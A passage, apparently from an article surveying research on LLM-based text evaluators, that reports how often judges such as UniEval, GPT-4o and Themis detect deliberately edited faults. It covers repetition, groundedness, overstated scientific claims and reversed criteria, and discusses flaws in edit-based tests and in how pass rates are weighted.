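| UniEval | 0.349 | 76% | 0.487 | 4% |
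| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.508 | 48% | 0.473 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.562 | 6% | 0.616 | 2% |

On Topical-Chat, UniEval and GPT-3.5 had almost the same correlation, but GPT-3.5 failed on repetition ten times as often. UniEval's weakness appeared only on DailyDialog. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that Topical-Chat's longer replies make repetition easier to spot. Training may also matter. UniEval's developers built its dialogue training data from Topical-Chat, so DailyDialog was out of domain. Vasselli and colleagues also had to rewrite some of UniEval's questions for DailyDialog, which makes the cause harder to identify.

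For groundedness, the reported correlations on Topical-Chat are 0.452 for UniEval, 0.321 for GPT-3.5 and 0.533 for GPT-4o. Calculating GPT-4o's score from the probabilities of the five possible ratings, instead of using the rating it gave, reduced its correlation to 0.132. Its correlation for overall quality hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall quality would have missed the drop.

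The attacks are a weaker test of groundedness. A reply that only recites the supplied fact is poor conversation, but it uses the fact and makes no unsupported claim, so its relevance score should fall while its groundedness score stays high. An evaluator could rank the original reply first overall without making this distinction.

### Edits with newer judges

In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how well seven judges from several companies detect whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. This is close to groundedness in the sense of whether the evidence supports the claim. An edit might extend the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" to all basins, or strengthen it to a claim that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

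Chen and colleagues converted the judges' scores into verdicts, using cut-offs that kept invariance at 0.90 or above. Average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that should have mattered. All seven judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim broader than edits that made it more certain. Looser cut-offs would catch more changes but cause more false alarms.

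The opposite experiment keeps the text and changes the aspect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to reverse the meaning of the criterion for each of 1,000 health conversations. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict changed for only 16.8% of responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those from LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. Even so, the result suggests that evaluators may generalise poorly to new aspects, where they have little except the definition to rely on.

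In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) examined the internal activity of two fine-tuned evaluators, Themis and the smaller Prometheus 2. They made eight kinds of small edit to news summaries, then replaced parts of a model's activity on the edited summary with its activity on the original, to see which parts restored the original rating. Themis typically gave a 2 to summaries with swapped names and a 4 to those with wrong tenses. These ratings cover only summaries whose rating changed after the edit, so they don't show how many errors Themis missed.

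Llama 3 8B, the model behind Themis, already handled errors in much the same way before it was trained as an evaluator. Vasava and Jiang conclude that fine-tuning adjusted an existing process more than it created a new one. This fits the results on held-out aspects, where a backbone without evaluator training often achieves much of the trained evaluator's performance.

### Problems with edited texts

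It is hard to edit a text so that only one aspect of its quality changes. One of the 18 edits replaces "a Samsung tablet" with "a Korean-brand device" to make a summary less informative, but this also adds the brand's nationality. Another edit, which adds unsupported details in extra clauses, lowered GPT-3.5's simplicity score by 1.10. This drop counts as confusion under the test's design, although a longer sentence with more clauses is arguably less simple. Forty annotators checked which aspects the edits affected. Given detailed definitions, they agreed with the researchers 94% of the time, but they saw edits of only four original texts.

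Edits also tend to be cruder than real mistakes. In three sentences, the contradictory version of Josh's summary changes how sure he is, what Brian recommends and when they will talk. A chatbot is more likely to get one detail wrong in an otherwise accurate reply.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) produces errors more naturally by planting a false value in the passages that a model uses to write an answer, so any resulting error appears in the model's own prose. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then judge the answer against the original passages, without being told about the change. The writing model may ignore the false value, so a separate check records whether the answer adopted it.

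Pass rates also depend on how many tests there are of each fault, which may not match how often the faults occur in use. Suppose evaluator A catches 95% of altered facts and 50% of unsupported additions, while evaluator B catches 70% and 80%. With equal numbers of each test, B scores 75% and A scores 72.5%. But if nine in ten of a refund chatbot's errors are altered facts and the rest are unsupported additions, A catches 90.5% of the chatbot's errors and B catches 71%. The developer can estimate how common each fault is by having people label a few hundred of the chatbot's replies.
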